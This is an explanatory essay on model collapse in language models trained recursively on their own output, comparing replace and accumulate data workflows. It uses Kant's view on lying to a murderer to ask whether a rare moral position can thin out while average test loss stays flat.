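# Does keeping old data protect rare moral positions when language models train on their own output?

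## What is model collapse, and what would it mean for a moral position to survive it?

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. Developers train it on a large body of writing until it gives high probability to the kind of thing people write. They then generate new text by sampling, which means picking each next word at random in proportion to the probability the model gives it. People wrote nearly all of the training text for the early large models. Language models now produce a growing share of the text on the web, so developers who gather web text to train the next model also gather the output of earlier ones.

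Model collapse is the degradation of generative models over successive rounds of training on model output. Rare content tends to disappear first, so a moral view that few people defend in writing may be lost early.

### The retraining loop

In the simplest loop, a model trains on *n* texts and generates *n* new ones, the next model trains on those, and the process repeats. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, note that each new model in this loop depends only on the dataset just before it, so later rounds cannot look up what an earlier round lost. Real loops are more complicated because a new model also trains on text from competitors' models, a case that *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) examines.

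The claim that rare content disappears first traces back to *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024; preprint 2023). The paper describes two stages. In early model collapse, the model begins to lose information about the tails of the distribution, which are the things people seldom write. In late model collapse, it settles on a distribution that looks little like the original and often has far less variety. The early stage matters more for a rare view, because a model can lose that view while still writing fluently about almost everything else.

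Shumailov and colleagues name three sources of error that build up from round to round. A model may be too simple to represent the data, and the training procedure may introduce biases. The main source is sampling, because a finite sample can miss rare outcomes. A plain table of counts can stand in for the language model. If an outcome has probability 1/*M* and each round draws *M* samples, the outcome appears once on average but has about a 37% chance of not appearing at all. After one miss, the table gives it probability zero, and it can never come back. The counts of common outcomes also vary at random, but they start much further from zero.

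If the counting version of the loop runs forever, only one outcome remains. The chance that a given outcome is the one that remains equals its original probability, so an outcome that starts at 2% has a 98% chance of eventually disappearing and a 2% chance of taking over completely. Its *expected* share stays at 2% throughout, even though it nearly always disappears.

A word can take a long time to disappear. Suresh and colleagues prove that the time a loop takes to lose a word grows roughly in proportion to the number of times the word occurred in the original data. If it occurred λ times, the chance that it is still present after *k* rounds is at least 1 − e^(−λ/*k*). In a dataset of 1,000 texts, their bounds give an item with 20 occurrences at least a 63% chance of lasting 20 rounds, and an item with two occurrences at most about a 36% chance. These results concern word counts under nearly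 ideal fitting, and Suresh and colleagues describe their distributions as almost toy-like.

Shumailov and colleagues also ran the loop on a language model, Meta's OPT-125m, which is small at 125 million parameters. They fine-tuned it (trained the existing model further) on a collection of Wikipedia text, had it continue every passage, fine-tuned the next model on those continuations, and repeated the process for several generations. When they kept none of the original text after the first round, the models got noticeably worse at predicting real text. When they mixed in a random 10% of the original each time, the damage was minor. The generated text drifted toward passages to which the first model already assigned a high probability. It also came to include strange errors. Given a prompt about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of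 different colours.

These runs are a harsh test because they generated text with beam search, which selects high-probability continuations instead of sampling freely. Beam search favors typical text even in a single round, so it may account for part of the drift.

### What happens to the old data

The loop above discards the human data after the first round, a workflow researchers call *replace*. *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) objects that developers don't delete the internet after training a model, and that early alarming results depended on the assumption that they do. Under the alternative, *accumulate*, each new model trains on the original human data plus all the synthetic data produced so far. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compared the two and found that test error climbs under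 replace but stays bounded under accumulate.

When data accumulates, each model needs more computing power to train than the one before. *Collapse or Thrive?* (Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) therefore adds a middle case, *accumulate-and-subsample*, in which the developer keeps all the data but trains each model on a random sample of fixed size.

Suppose there are 1,000 human texts and each model adds 1,000 synthetic ones. The number of human texts in each model's training data is then as follows.

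| Round | Replace | Accumulate | Accumulate-and-subsample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 of 1,000 (100%) | 1,000 of 1,000 (100%) | 1,000 of 1,000 (100%) |
| 2 | 0 of 1,000 (0%) | 1,000 of 2,000 (50%) | about 500 of 1,000 (50%) |
| 3 | 0 of 1,000 (0%) | 1,000 of 3,000 (33%) | about 333 of 1,000 (33%) |
| 4 | 0 of 1,000 (0%) | 1,000 of 4,000 (25%) | about 250 of 1,000 (25%) |
| 5 | 0 of 1,000 (0%) | 1,000 of 5,000 (20%) | about 200 of 1,000 (20%) |

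In the last two columns, the human fraction is 1/*t* at round *t*, so it approaches zero in both. Under accumulate, every model still trains on every human text, while under subsampling, any particular training run leaves out most of them. Both scenarios are more pessimistic than reality in one respect, because they omit new human writing, which Kazdan and colleagues expect to keep arriving.

### What the scores measure

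"Test error" needs a definition, because a good deal hangs on it. Developers hold back some human text, the test set, and never train on it. Then they check how much probability the model gives to each token (a word or piece of a word) in that text, given the tokens before it. *Average test loss* is the mean negative logarithm of those probabilities:

L = −(1/N) · Σ log q(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁)

Here q is the model's probability and N is the number of tokens. A lower L is better. *Perplexity* is e^L. Jurafsky and Martin (2025) explain in *Speech and Language Processing* that it can be read as the effective number of words the model is choosing between at each step. Some papers on collapse use the term *population risk* for the expected loss over the whole distribution of human text, which the test set lets us estimate.

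Even a perfect model has some loss, because people are not fully predictable. *Excess loss* is what remains after subtracting that minimum. If p is the true distribution of human text x and q is the model's, then

excess loss = Σ p(x) · log [p(x) / q(x)]

Statisticians know this quantity as the KL divergence from p to q. It is zero only when the model matches the human distribution exactly.

*Tail risk* uses the same loss but averages it over rare examples only:

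tail risk = average of −log q(x) over texts x in the tail

Average loss and tail risk can move in opposite directions, as a toy example from Jurafsky and Martin shows. Their language has three words, red, green and blue, and the test text is four reds and a blue. A model that gives each word a probability of one third has a perplexity of 3 on this text. A second model, which has learned that red is common, gives red 0.8 and the other two 0.1 each, and its perplexity is much better at 1.89. But its loss on blue is log 10, or about 2.30, compared with log 3, or about 1.10, for the first model. The average improves even though the loss on the rare word doubles, because an average counts each kind of text as often as it occurs, and blue occurs only once.

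Whether a model has "collapsed" depends on the definition used. Schaeffer and colleagues reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions, including rising population risk, shrinking variance, the disappearance of rare data and the appearance of made-up data. In their example, the OPT-125m runs in the 2023 preprint, perplexity on real text rose at first, then fell back and levelled off at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. They argue that this is not collapse under several of the eight definitions. The preprint called it collapse because later models had begun to write things the original never would.

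The studies that compare discarding old data with keeping it measure population risk, the model's average loss on the real data distribution. As of March 2025, Schaeffer and colleagues knew of no work that linked other kinds of collapse, including the loss of rare data, to how old data is handled. They expect average loss to stay under control in realistic conditions. They also expect some rare real data to be lost, but they do not know how much or how fast.

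### A rare moral position

In a short essay published in 1797, Immanuel Kant considers a would-be murderer who demands to know where a friend is hiding. Only a confident lie might save the friend, but Kant says that one must still tell the truth. Timmermann (2025), in *Bidding farewell to Kant’s ‘murderer at the door’*, reports that interpreters have called the essay "grotesque" and "morally perverse", and that it has done more than Kant's other works to put students off his moral theory.

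It makes a good running example because the position is clear and unpopular, and has serious defenders. For the arithmetic, we will assume that 2% of human texts on the question take Kant's side, though this figure doesn't come from a survey. The position is far rarer than 2% in a whole training set, because very little human writing discusses lying to murderers.

Most of the theory above concerns rare words, each a single item that a sample either contains or lacks. A moral position is instead a large set of possible texts, and its *share* is the fraction of texts on the question that fall in that set. Even a rare position can be expressed in common words. For example, "Lying is always wrong, even to save a friend" uses only words that a model must retain to write English.

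The position also doesn't depend on any one formulation. Kant argued from the philosophy of law that a right to lie would undermine contracts. Timmermann notes that the Göttingen theologian Johann David Michaelis had made the same argument in 1750, and that by the 1790s Kant also considered truthfulness a duty to oneself. The case itself is much older, with roots in the Hebrew Bible and Xenophon, and Augustine treated it formally. Someone could hold the view today on religious grounds without having heard of Kant.

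A position with many phrasings is harder to lose than a word that occurs equally often in one fixed form, since a model can lose some of the phrasings and keep the view. A neural network can also recombine what it has learned and produce a defence of Kant that appears nowhere in its training data, so a round with no Kantian texts need not eliminate the position, whereas it would eliminate it from a table of counts. But the loss of a position is harder to notice. Two essays on the murderer case can use nearly the same words and reach opposite conclusions because of a single "not". If the essays that forbid the lie become scarcer, the vocabulary stays as rich and the prose as fluent as before.

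### Three senses of survival

In one sense, the Kantian view survives many rounds of the loop if texts that defend it remain in the data pool. Keeping old data guarantees this almost by definition. If 20 of 1,000 human texts on the question are Kantian, all 20 stay in the pool, but a given model may not train on them. Under accumulate, every model trains on all 20, while under accumulate-and-subsample, the fifth model trains on about four, and the hundredth has roughly a four in five chance of training on none. The hundredth model's data may still include Kantian texts that earlier models generated.

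A more demanding sense of survival concerns how often models express a position when nobody steers them. One test is whether about one answer in fifty takes Kant's side when people ask a model if one may lie to save a life. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen et al., 2024) calls a model distributionally pluralistic when it is as likely to give each response as some reference population is. Here that population would be the people who wrote the original texts. A position is *thinning* if its share of the model's answers falls, and has reached *extinction* if its share is zero or too small for anyone ever to sample it.

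In the remaining sense, the Kantian position survives if a model can defend it well on request, even if the model never volunteers it. Sorensen and colleagues call a model steerable when it can faithfully reflect a given perspective if asked to. Timmermann remarks that a lecturer's three-sentence summary is enough to put students off Kant's view, and many texts summarise it only to reject it. Those texts do not count toward the position's share, but a model can still learn from them what the position is. A model trained mainly on such texts might state the conclusion reliably but explain the reasons for it poorly.

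These can vary independently, and the middle one drives the loop, because what models write by default goes into the pool from which the next models learn. A model's ability to defend Kant adds nothing to that pool unless people ask for the defence and publish the result. This doesn't settle whether a model *ought* to give the Kantian answer one time in fifty. Sorensen and colleagues list proportionality as a limitation of distributional pluralism, since it would have a model repeat harmful opinions as often as people hold them. It is still useful to know whether the share of Kantian answers is falling, whatever that share should be.

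Keeping human data in the training mix keeps average test loss bounded and the old texts in the pool. The question is whether it also keeps a rare moral position near its original share of what models write, and leaves models able to argue for it. The alternative is that a view that starts at 2% could fall to 1%, and then to 0.1%, while the average loss hardly changes and every archived copy of Kant's essay remains in the training data.

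## What do the accumulation studies measure and prove?

The evidence that keeping old data helps comes from experiments on small models and theorems about much simpler ones. Most of the results concern average test loss, but a few cover other properties, such as what a model generates or how varied its output is, which are more directly relevant to whether a rare moral position survives.

### Small models and children's stories

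Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained chains of language models from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of about 470 million tokens of short stories at a kindergarten reading level. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the stories, so even the "real" data in this experiment came from language models and probably contains fewer oddities than human writing.

The chains used a GPT-2 model with 9 million parameters and Llama 2 models with 12, 42 and 125 million. Each model trained for one pass over its data and then generated a new dataset as large as TinyStories. The next model started from scratch and trained either on the new dataset alone (replace) or on all the data so far (accumulate). Test loss on held-out TinyStories text was as follows.

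| Model | 1st model | 4th, accumulate | 4th, replace | 10th, replace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9M | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 | 2.91 |
| GPT-2, 9M, temperature 0.3 | 1.82 | 1.75 | 5.82 | 9.85 |
| Llama 2, 12M | 2.06 | 1.94 | 2.72 | not run |
| Llama 2, 42M | 1.90 | 1.76 | 2.52 | not run |
| Llama 2, 125M | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 | not run |

Loss rose in every chain under replace and fell slightly in every chain under accumulate. Ten rounds of replace raised the GPT-2 model's perplexity from about 6 to about 18. The writing also deteriorated, and by the eighth round of replace the largest Llama model was producing non-words such as "possibilitant".

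The improvement under accumulate is partly due to longer training. The fourth model trains on four times as much text as the first, so it takes more training steps, and one pass was not enough to train these models fully. In a side experiment on a fifth of the dataset, three passes instead of one cut the first model's loss from 2.56 to 1.99 without any synthetic text. A fair test of the synthetic stories would use a comparison model trained for the same number of steps on the original stories alone, but the first column doesn't show that model.

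Extra text does not explain the whole difference between the two workflows, though. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also ran a version of the replace workflow in which the synthetic dataset grew each round to match the size of the accumulated one. The fourth GPT-2 model still got worse, with a loss of 2.18.

The second row of the table covers sampling at a *temperature* of 0.3. Temperature is a setting that sharpens or flattens a model's probabilities before it samples. At 1.0 the probabilities are unchanged, and at 0.3 the model favors likely tokens much more strongly. If a model gives two options 98% and 2%, sampling at 0.3 cuts the less likely option to about two in a million. Under replace, this ruined the chain. Under accumulate, it moved the fourth model's loss only from 1.74 to 1.75, although three quarters of that model's training text came from sampling that hardly ever produced an unlikely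 word. We can't tell from these figures whether the model kept the rare content or lost it with little effect on the average.

### Faces without glasses

Gerstgrasser and colleagues repeated the comparison on drug molecules and faces. With a model that generates the molecules' three-dimensional shapes, test loss stayed roughly constant over eight rounds of accumulation, but the results for faces were less clear-cut.

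For the faces, they used variational autoencoders, which learn to compress an image into a short code and rebuild the image from it. To generate a new face, the model draws a code at random and decodes it. The original data came from CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 photographs of faces, and each model added 163,000 generated images. Under replace, the chain eventually produced a single face over and over. Under accumulate, test loss also rose, though much more slowly, and the generated faces still varied in major features such as gender, but the model no longer seemed to generate glasses and other accessories.

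The same model could still accurately reconstruct a real photograph of someone wearing glasses, including the glasses. Gerstgrasser and colleagues suggest that the codes for such details had come to take up a smaller part of the code space, so random draws seldom landed there. The model could still depict a minority feature but had mostly stopped doing so unprompted. Test loss for these models includes reconstruction error on real photographs, so being able to reconstruct glasses improves the score even if the model rarely generates them.

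This result is the closest parallel in the accumulation experiments to a rare position fading from a model's default output while its data stay in the pool, but it is weak evidence. The comparison rests on sample images, with no count of how many show glasses in each round. Also, an autoencoder reconstructs from one set of codes and generates from another, whereas a language model sampling at temperature 1.0 uses the same probabilities that its test loss scores. There is therefore less room for a language model's output to diverge from what its test loss measures.

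### Where π²/6 comes from

Gerstgrasser and colleagues used linear regression to explain why accumulation limits the damage. The task is to predict a number y from d features x. The true rule is y = x·w* plus random noise with variance σ², and the modeller starts with T real examples. In each round, the latest model produces T new labels for the same inputs, with fresh noise of the same variance, and the modeller adds the new batch to the training data.

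Let eᵢ be the error that the noise in batch i would cause if someone fitted a model to that batch alone. The first model sees only real data, so its weights are

w₁ = w* + e₁

Every batch has the same inputs, so the best fit to the whole pool is the plain average of the best fits to the separate batches. At round n, the n − 1 older batches average out to wₙ₋₁, because that is how the previous model got its weights. The previous model generated the new batch, whose own best fit is therefore wₙ₋₁ + eₙ. Averaging the two in proportion to their size gives

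wₙ = [(n − 1)/n] · wₙ₋₁ + (1/n) · (wₙ₋₁ + eₙ) = wₙ₋₁ + eₙ/n

Working back to the first round,

wₙ = w* + e₁ + e₂/2 + e₃/3 + … + eₙ/n

Test error here is the expected squared distance from the true rule. The noise in different rounds is independent and averages zero, so the cross terms vanish and only the squares remain:

test error = [σ²d/(T − d − 1)] · (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

The factor in square brackets is the error of a model trained on real data alone. The sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.645. When each new batch replaces the old data, the model fits only the newest batch, so wₙ = wₙ₋₁ + eₙ with no division by n, and the error grows n-fold. If the modeller replaces the data but draws a larger synthetic set each time, the multiplier is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n, which grows slowly but without bound.

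| Round | Replace | Replace, with growing synthetic sets | Accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.50 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.28 | 1.46 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.93 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.19 | 1.63 |
| Limit | no limit | no limit | 1.645 |

The error stays bounded because each new batch is a smaller part of the pool than the last, so each round moves the model less. A position's share of the pool also moves less each round, so it can drift at first and then more or less stops changing. In the formula, the real data doesn't pull the model back toward the truth. The first model's error, e₁, stays at full weight forever, and later rounds don't correct it.

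The derivation also assumes that the noise averages zero. If each model's labels are instead biased in the same direction by a small amount b, round n adds b/n to the error in the weights, for a total of about 1.9b by the tenth round and 4.2b by the hundredth. The total keeps growing, very slowly, for as long as the loop runs. A language model would have this kind of bias if it expressed a minority view slightly less often than its training data did.

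### Beyond regression

Linear regression is very different from a language model. In *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse*, Dey and Donoho (2024) extend the bound to exponential families, which include the normal, binomial and Poisson distributions as well as logistic regression. They show that, when samples are large, a chain of such models behaves like a simple Gaussian process whichever family it belongs to. The expected KL divergence from the truth, which is the excess loss, is multiplied by n under replace and by the sum of 1/i² under accumulate, as in linear regression.

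They also express the result as statistical efficiency. After any number of rounds, a model trained on the accumulated data is about as accurate as one trained only on at least 6/π², or about 61%, of the real data. For a model that starts with 1,000 human texts, that is equivalent to training on at least about 608 of them. If each round's synthetic text replaces the earlier data instead, the equivalent after ten rounds is 100 human texts.

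The last layer of a language model, which turns internal features into word probabilities, has the form that Dey and Donoho's theorem requires. The layers beneath it don't, so the theorem applies to a network only if those layers stay fixed. The theorem also keeps the number of rounds constant while the sample size goes to infinity. At round 50, for example, real text is always 2% of the pool, but the amount of real text grows without limit as the sample size increases.

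Barzilai and Shamir (2025), in *When Models Don't Collapse*, remove the second restriction. They study maximum likelihood estimation, which means choosing the parameters that give the training data the highest probability. Language-model training aims at the same thing when it minimises loss. Data accumulate, at n samples per round. Their theorem has three assumptions:

- The true distribution belongs to the family of models, with some room around it. Different parameters give different distributions, and all models in the family agree on which outcomes are possible at all.
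- Near the truth, log-probabilities change smoothly as the parameters change. Their gradients are rarely large, and their second and third derivatives are bounded.
- Near the truth, the data can pin down every parameter. Formally, the smallest eigenvalue of the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sharply the likelihood responds to a change in parameters, is at least some λ₀ > 0.

Let T now be the number of rounds, d the number of parameters and δ the probability of failure that one is willing to accept. If n is at least c · (log T + 1)² · log²(7dT/δ), then with probability at least 1 − δ the model after T rounds, q, stays close to the true distribution p:

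KL(p ‖ q) ≤ C · log(4d/δ) / n

TV(p, q) ≤ C · √(log(4d/δ) / n)

TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that p and q give to any set of texts. A small TV therefore also limits how far a rare position's share can move. Neither bound contains T. More rounds require more samples in each round, but for a model with 100 million parameters and a 1% chance of failure, a hundredfold increase from 10 rounds to 1,000 raises the required n only about eightfold. The proof uses the same shrinking steps as the regression argument, with some extra work because later errors depend on earlier ones.

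Barzilai and Shamir think that neural networks mostly satisfy their assumptions, at least approximately. For instance, a language model never gives any token a probability of exactly zero, so the same texts are possible under every model. The third assumption is harder to meet for rare content. Suppose some parameter affects only texts about lying to murderers. Few texts provide information about that parameter, so λ₀ can't be much larger than the fraction of texts on the subject. The constant C grows as λ₀ shrinks. The theorem would still hold for such a position, but with a realistic amount of text the guarantee could be too loose to be useful.

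### Training on a sample of the pool

All these theorems assume that the training set grows forever. Kazdan and colleagues tested accumulate-and-subsample, which keeps the training set at a fixed size, in five settings: fitting Gaussians, estimating densities, linear regression, pretraining on TinyStories and fine-tuning a language model on instructions. In each setting, test loss ended up between the losses for the other two workflows. It usually levelled off, but at a higher value than under accumulate.

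The studies do not prove that the error always levels off in this workflow. Dey and Donoho simulated a million runs of their Gaussian process for it, each 100 rounds long. The error seemed to settle above π²/6 times its starting value, but they could not tell whether it had converged or was still rising very slowly.

Subsampling reduces both the number and the proportion of human texts in a training run. Kazdan and colleagues measured the effect of each by fine-tuning the 2-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2 on many mixtures of real and synthetic examples. Both affected test loss, but the number of real examples explained more of the variation (an R² of 0.59, against 0.34 for the proportion). Adding about a thousand synthetic examples helped when there were 1,024 real examples or fewer. With more real examples, adding synthetic ones almost always hurt, and real data alone could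 beat a mixture that contained ten times as many real examples.

Their work on Gaussians contains a rare theorem about something other than loss. Under replace, the spread of a fitted bell curve shrinks toward zero, so outlying values disappear. Under full accumulation, with n samples per round, the expected variance settles at a fixed fraction of the original:

final variance / original variance = sin(π/√n) / (π/√n)

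That comes to 84% for 10 samples per round, 98.4% for 100 and 99.8% for 1,000. So accumulation protects the tails of a bell curve. But those tails can't shrink unless the whole curve narrows. Essays defending Kant are more like a small separate cluster, which could shrink without much effect on the overall spread.

Density estimation was an exception. A kernel density estimator places a small blur around every data point and adds the blurs together. In its simplest form, its test loss can grow without limit even when data accumulate. This is probably because each round spreads the data a little further, which is the kind of lean described above, and the 1/n weights only slow the growth. Kazdan and colleagues consider the growth too slow to matter in practice, and a better choice of blur width prevents it.

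### Accumulated data that still collapse

Barzilai and Shamir also asked whether their assumptions are necessary. They constructed two families of models that learn well from real data but collapse once synthetic data are added. These cases are more interesting than models that can't learn the truth even from unlimited real data, which would be expected to fail.

In one, the true distribution is uniform between 0 and 1. The model has a parameter, α, whose correct value is zero. A positive α moves α/2 of the total probability from the top end of the interval to the region between 2 and 3, where real data never fall. Half of the moved probability sits in a spike, which the model can place anywhere in that region and which becomes extremely narrow as α increases.

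The largest of n real samples always falls slightly short of 1, so the best fit sets α to about 1/(2n) instead of zero. The first model is then almost perfect, but it gives a probability of about 1/(4n) to the empty region. When it generates n samples, there is roughly a one in five chance that at least one lands there. If one does, raising α and placing the spike on that sample makes it extremely likely under the next model. Maximum likelihood selects that fit, so the second model ends up far from the truth even though all n real samples are still in its training data.

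The family in this example depends on n, which somewhat weakens the example. The other construction uses a single family for every sample size. Generated samples move outward through a chain of intervals until one reaches a region where a spike fits best. Collapse then takes more than one round, but the number of rounds can grow arbitrarily slowly with n. For instance, it could grow in proportion to log log n, which is only about 3 when n is a billion.

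Barzilai and Shamir call both constructions artificial. Each depends on a model in which a slight change in the parameters can transform the whole distribution, and they doubt that a counterexample could exist without such jumps. In both cases, the chain fails because it ends up at a value that the real data never contained, not because it loses something rare. The examples still show that keeping the old data is not enough by itself, and that a guarantee must also assume something about the model.

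### A penalty that more data can't remove

*Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. It reports that even 1% synthetic data can cause collapse, and that mixing in real data doesn't generally fix it.

Their main setting is again linear regression, but with one round of training on a fixed mixture. A fraction p₂ of the examples is synthetic and comes from a slightly wrong rule, and c² measures how wrong it is. With plenty of data, the best fit is a weighted average of the two rules, so it misses the true one by p₂ times the gap between them. Squaring the miss gives the last term of their formula, where n is now the total number of examples:

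test error ≈ σ²d/n + p₂²c²

More data shrink the first term but not the second. Test error therefore stops falling at p₂²c² unless the synthetic fraction goes to zero. Dohmatob and colleagues call this plateau strong model collapse.

The plateau can be very low. With 100 features and σ² and c² both set to 1, 1% synthetic data gives a plateau of 0.0001, and the ordinary error from limited data stays above that until n reaches a million. If half the data is synthetic, the plateau is 0.25, and the ordinary error falls to that level at about 400 examples. Dohmatob and colleagues also trained GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters on mixtures of original and synthetic children's stories. Even moderate amounts of good synthetic text slowed the improvement that came with more data, and they expect an eventual plateau. Weighting the two sources differently did not solve the problem in the regression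 model, because with enough real data the best weight for the synthetic part approached zero.

This is compatible with the π²/6 bound because the two analyses assume different flaws in the synthetic data. In the accumulation theorems, a synthetic batch is wrong only because the model that generated it learned from a finite sample. More data per round improves that model, so c² shrinks along with the ordinary error, and the ratio between them stays bounded. Dohmatob and colleagues hold c² fixed, which treats the synthetic source as having a flaw that more data can't reduce.

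A fixed defect, one that remains even when the training set doubles, is the more worrying possibility for a minority moral view, and it is plausible. Low-temperature sampling is one such defect, and a developer introduces another by training a model to give mainstream answers.

### Eight definitions and one forecast

The rest of the disagreement is over how to define collapse. Dohmatob and colleagues count any lasting increase in loss as collapse. In their theory, Gerstgrasser and colleagues reserve the term for error that grows forever. Schaeffer and colleagues, several of whom worked on the accumulation papers, applied their eight definitions of collapse to the regression loop, with the following results.

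| Definition of collapse | Accumulate | Replace |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss rises catastrophically | no | yes |
| Average loss rises at all | yes | yes |
| Average loss grows without limit | no | yes |
| Variance shrinks toward zero | no | no |
| Loss improves with more data at a different rate than with real data | yes | yes |
| Whole clusters of real data vanish or blur together | no | no |
| Rare real data disappear | no | no |
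| Made-up data appear | no | no |

The regression loop reuses the same inputs every round and adds noise of a known size, so it has no rare examples to lose. The "no" for rare data is therefore limited reassurance, especially since Replace also gets a "no".

Two groups drew opposite conclusions from an older image experiment because they defined collapse differently. Alemohammad and colleagues trained a face generator on a growing mixture of real and synthetic images. Its error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. They concluded that real data only delay an inevitable decline, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues concluded from the same curve that collapse was avoided. The error rose without diverging, so the experiment shows collapse if a rise in error is enough, but not if collapse requires divergence.

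Average error and the loss of rare data can also have separate causes. Schaeffer and colleagues show this for a bell curve when each generation's data replaces the previous generation's, measuring average error as a distance between distributions. The curve narrows and its tails vanish, but this adds only a limited amount to the distance. The distance grows without limit because the centre of the curve drifts away from the true mean. Preventing that drift would stop the distance from growing without limit, but the tails would still vanish.

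This may be why Schaeffer and colleagues defend accumulation but still forecast that some rare data will be lost. They expect much of the harm to fall on minority groups, and they want researchers to worry less about catastrophe and more about the loss of diversity they believe is already happening.

Their remark that nobody had connected the non-loss definitions to the handling of old data is slightly too strong. Kazdan and colleagues' variance theorem connects them for a bell curve, and the missing glasses connect them informally for images. These two results support different conclusions, and neither involves text.

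## Can a rare position thin out while average loss stays flat?

A rare position can thin out a great deal while average loss stays flat, because a position that few texts take, on a question that few texts discuss, has almost no effect on average test loss. The arithmetic below illustrates this using the definition of excess loss and a few stated assumptions. It is not a result from a published study, and it shows how much a position could thin out while the score stays flat, not how much it does in practice.

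### The cost of a tenfold fall

Suppose a single token gives the answer to a moral question. Some real text comes close to this. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) uses sentences that stop just before the verdict, such as "Lying to save innocent lives is morally", so the next word gives the answer. Commenters on the Reddit forum r/AmItheAsshole, where people ask strangers to judge their conduct, give their verdicts as standard acronyms, so "NTA" ("Not the Asshole") at the start of a comment is enough to show which side the commenter takes. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) uses 2,939 dilemmas from that forum.

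Let p be the share of human texts that give the Kantian answer about the murderer at the door, and q the share the model gives it. The excess loss per choice is

D = p · ln(p/q) + (1 − p) · ln[(1 − p)/(1 − q)]

If p is 2% and q is 0.2%, a tenfold fall, the model predicts the Kantian texts worse, which adds 0.02 × ln 10, or about 0.046, to the average loss. It predicts all the other texts slightly better, because it now gives the majority answer a probability of 99.8% instead of 98%, which subtracts about 0.018. The net increase is 0.028 nats per choice (a nat is the unit of loss when the logarithms are natural).

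Most tokens have nothing to do with the question. If one token in 10,000 settles a choice like this, and the model predicts the other 9,999 as well as before, average loss rises by 0.0000028 nats per token. That would raise a perplexity of 12 by about 0.00003.

| Model's share, from a human share of 2% | Excess loss per choice | Excess loss per token | Rise in a perplexity of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
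| 1% | 0.0039 | 0.0000004 | 0.000005 |
| 0.2% | 0.028 | 0.0000028 | 0.00003 |
| 0.02% | 0.073 | 0.0000073 | 0.00009 |
| One in a million | 0.18 | 0.000018 | 0.0002 |

In the last row, people would have to ask the question a million times to expect one Kantian answer, yet the perplexity is still only 12.0002. A model with a huge number of users would still give a Kantian answer occasionally. As *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out, large-scale use can turn low-probability events into eventual certainties. But those answers would add next to nothing to the next model's training data.

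When p is small and the model keeps a fraction r of the position's share, the formula is close to

D ≈ p · (r − 1 − ln r)

The increase in average loss is proportional to p, the share of texts that take the position. A tenfold fall from 0.2% raises average loss by a tenth as much as a tenfold fall from 2%, so losing the rarest positions raises it least.

One token in 10,000 is also a high estimate for a single question. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) classified samples from four pre-training datasets, leaving out code and mathematics, and found that 4.5% to 6.2% of documents leaned politically left or right. If documents average 1,000 tokens, and each left- or right-leaning document has two tokens that determine which political stance it takes, such tokens make up about one in 10,000. So the table is closer to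 showing how much average loss would rise if every minority political stance thinned out at once. Losing Kant's answer alone would raise it far less.

Even if every token settled such a choice, which is unrealistically often, and a 2% option fell to 0.2% each time, average loss would rise by only 0.028 nats. In the TinyStories experiments, the GPT-2 model's loss fell by nearly three times as much, 0.08 nats, between the first and fourth rounds of accumulation.

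The low-temperature version of that experiment added 0.01 nats to the average loss under accumulate. That increase could also cover a tenfold fall in the probability of a 2% option at one token in three, though we don't know whether this happened.

### Smaller than the noise

Two otherwise identical training runs end with slightly different losses if they use different random seeds, which set the model's starting weights and the order of its data. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) puts the standard deviation between seeds at about 0.0027 nats for a 50-million-parameter model. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) gives about 0.008 nats for a 300-million-parameter model with little training data. The tenfold fall in the table changes average loss by about a thousandth of the smaller figure.

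Perplexity also varies between seeds. *Three-Phase Transformer* (2026) reports a perplexity of 13.85 ± 0.046 for a very small model trained with five seeds, and the shift of 0.00003 is less than a thousandth of that spread.

A developer could reduce some of this noise by comparing two models on the same test text. If the models differed only in how they answered the murderer question, their losses on the rest of the text would cancel out and the difference would be easy to find. But successive models in a retraining loop differ a little at almost every token, so the developer can't tell from their average losses which differences are moral ones.

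### What bounded loss does guarantee

A finite bound on expected loss still rules out an answer disappearing completely. If people sometimes give an answer and the model gives it a probability of exactly zero, ln(p/q) is infinite, and so is the expected loss.

This protection is weak because the loss grows only with the logarithm of the factor by which the position shrinks. With an excess loss of 1 nat per choice, which is enormous for a question like this, a 2% position could still shrink to about one in 10²⁴.

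A small excess loss gives a much better guarantee. Kaji (2026), in *The Hellinger Bounds on the Kullback–Leibler Divergence and the Bernstein Norm*, includes a proof of the standard result that the squared Hellinger distance is never larger than the KL divergence. The squared Hellinger distance takes the square roots of the two sets of probabilities and adds up their squared differences. For a two-way choice, the result is

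(√p − √q)² + (√(1 − p) − √(1 − q))² ≤ D

The proof starts from the fact that ln √x is at most √x − 1 for any positive x, which rearranges to (√x − 1)² ≤ x − 1 − ln x. We apply this inequality twice, with x = q/p for the Kantian answer and x = (1 − q)/(1 − p) for the other. We then multiply the first result by p and the second by 1 − p, and add them. The left side becomes the sum of the two squares above. On the right, the x − 1 terms cancel and leave D.

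Dropping the second square gives a floor under the model's share:

√q ≥ √p − √D

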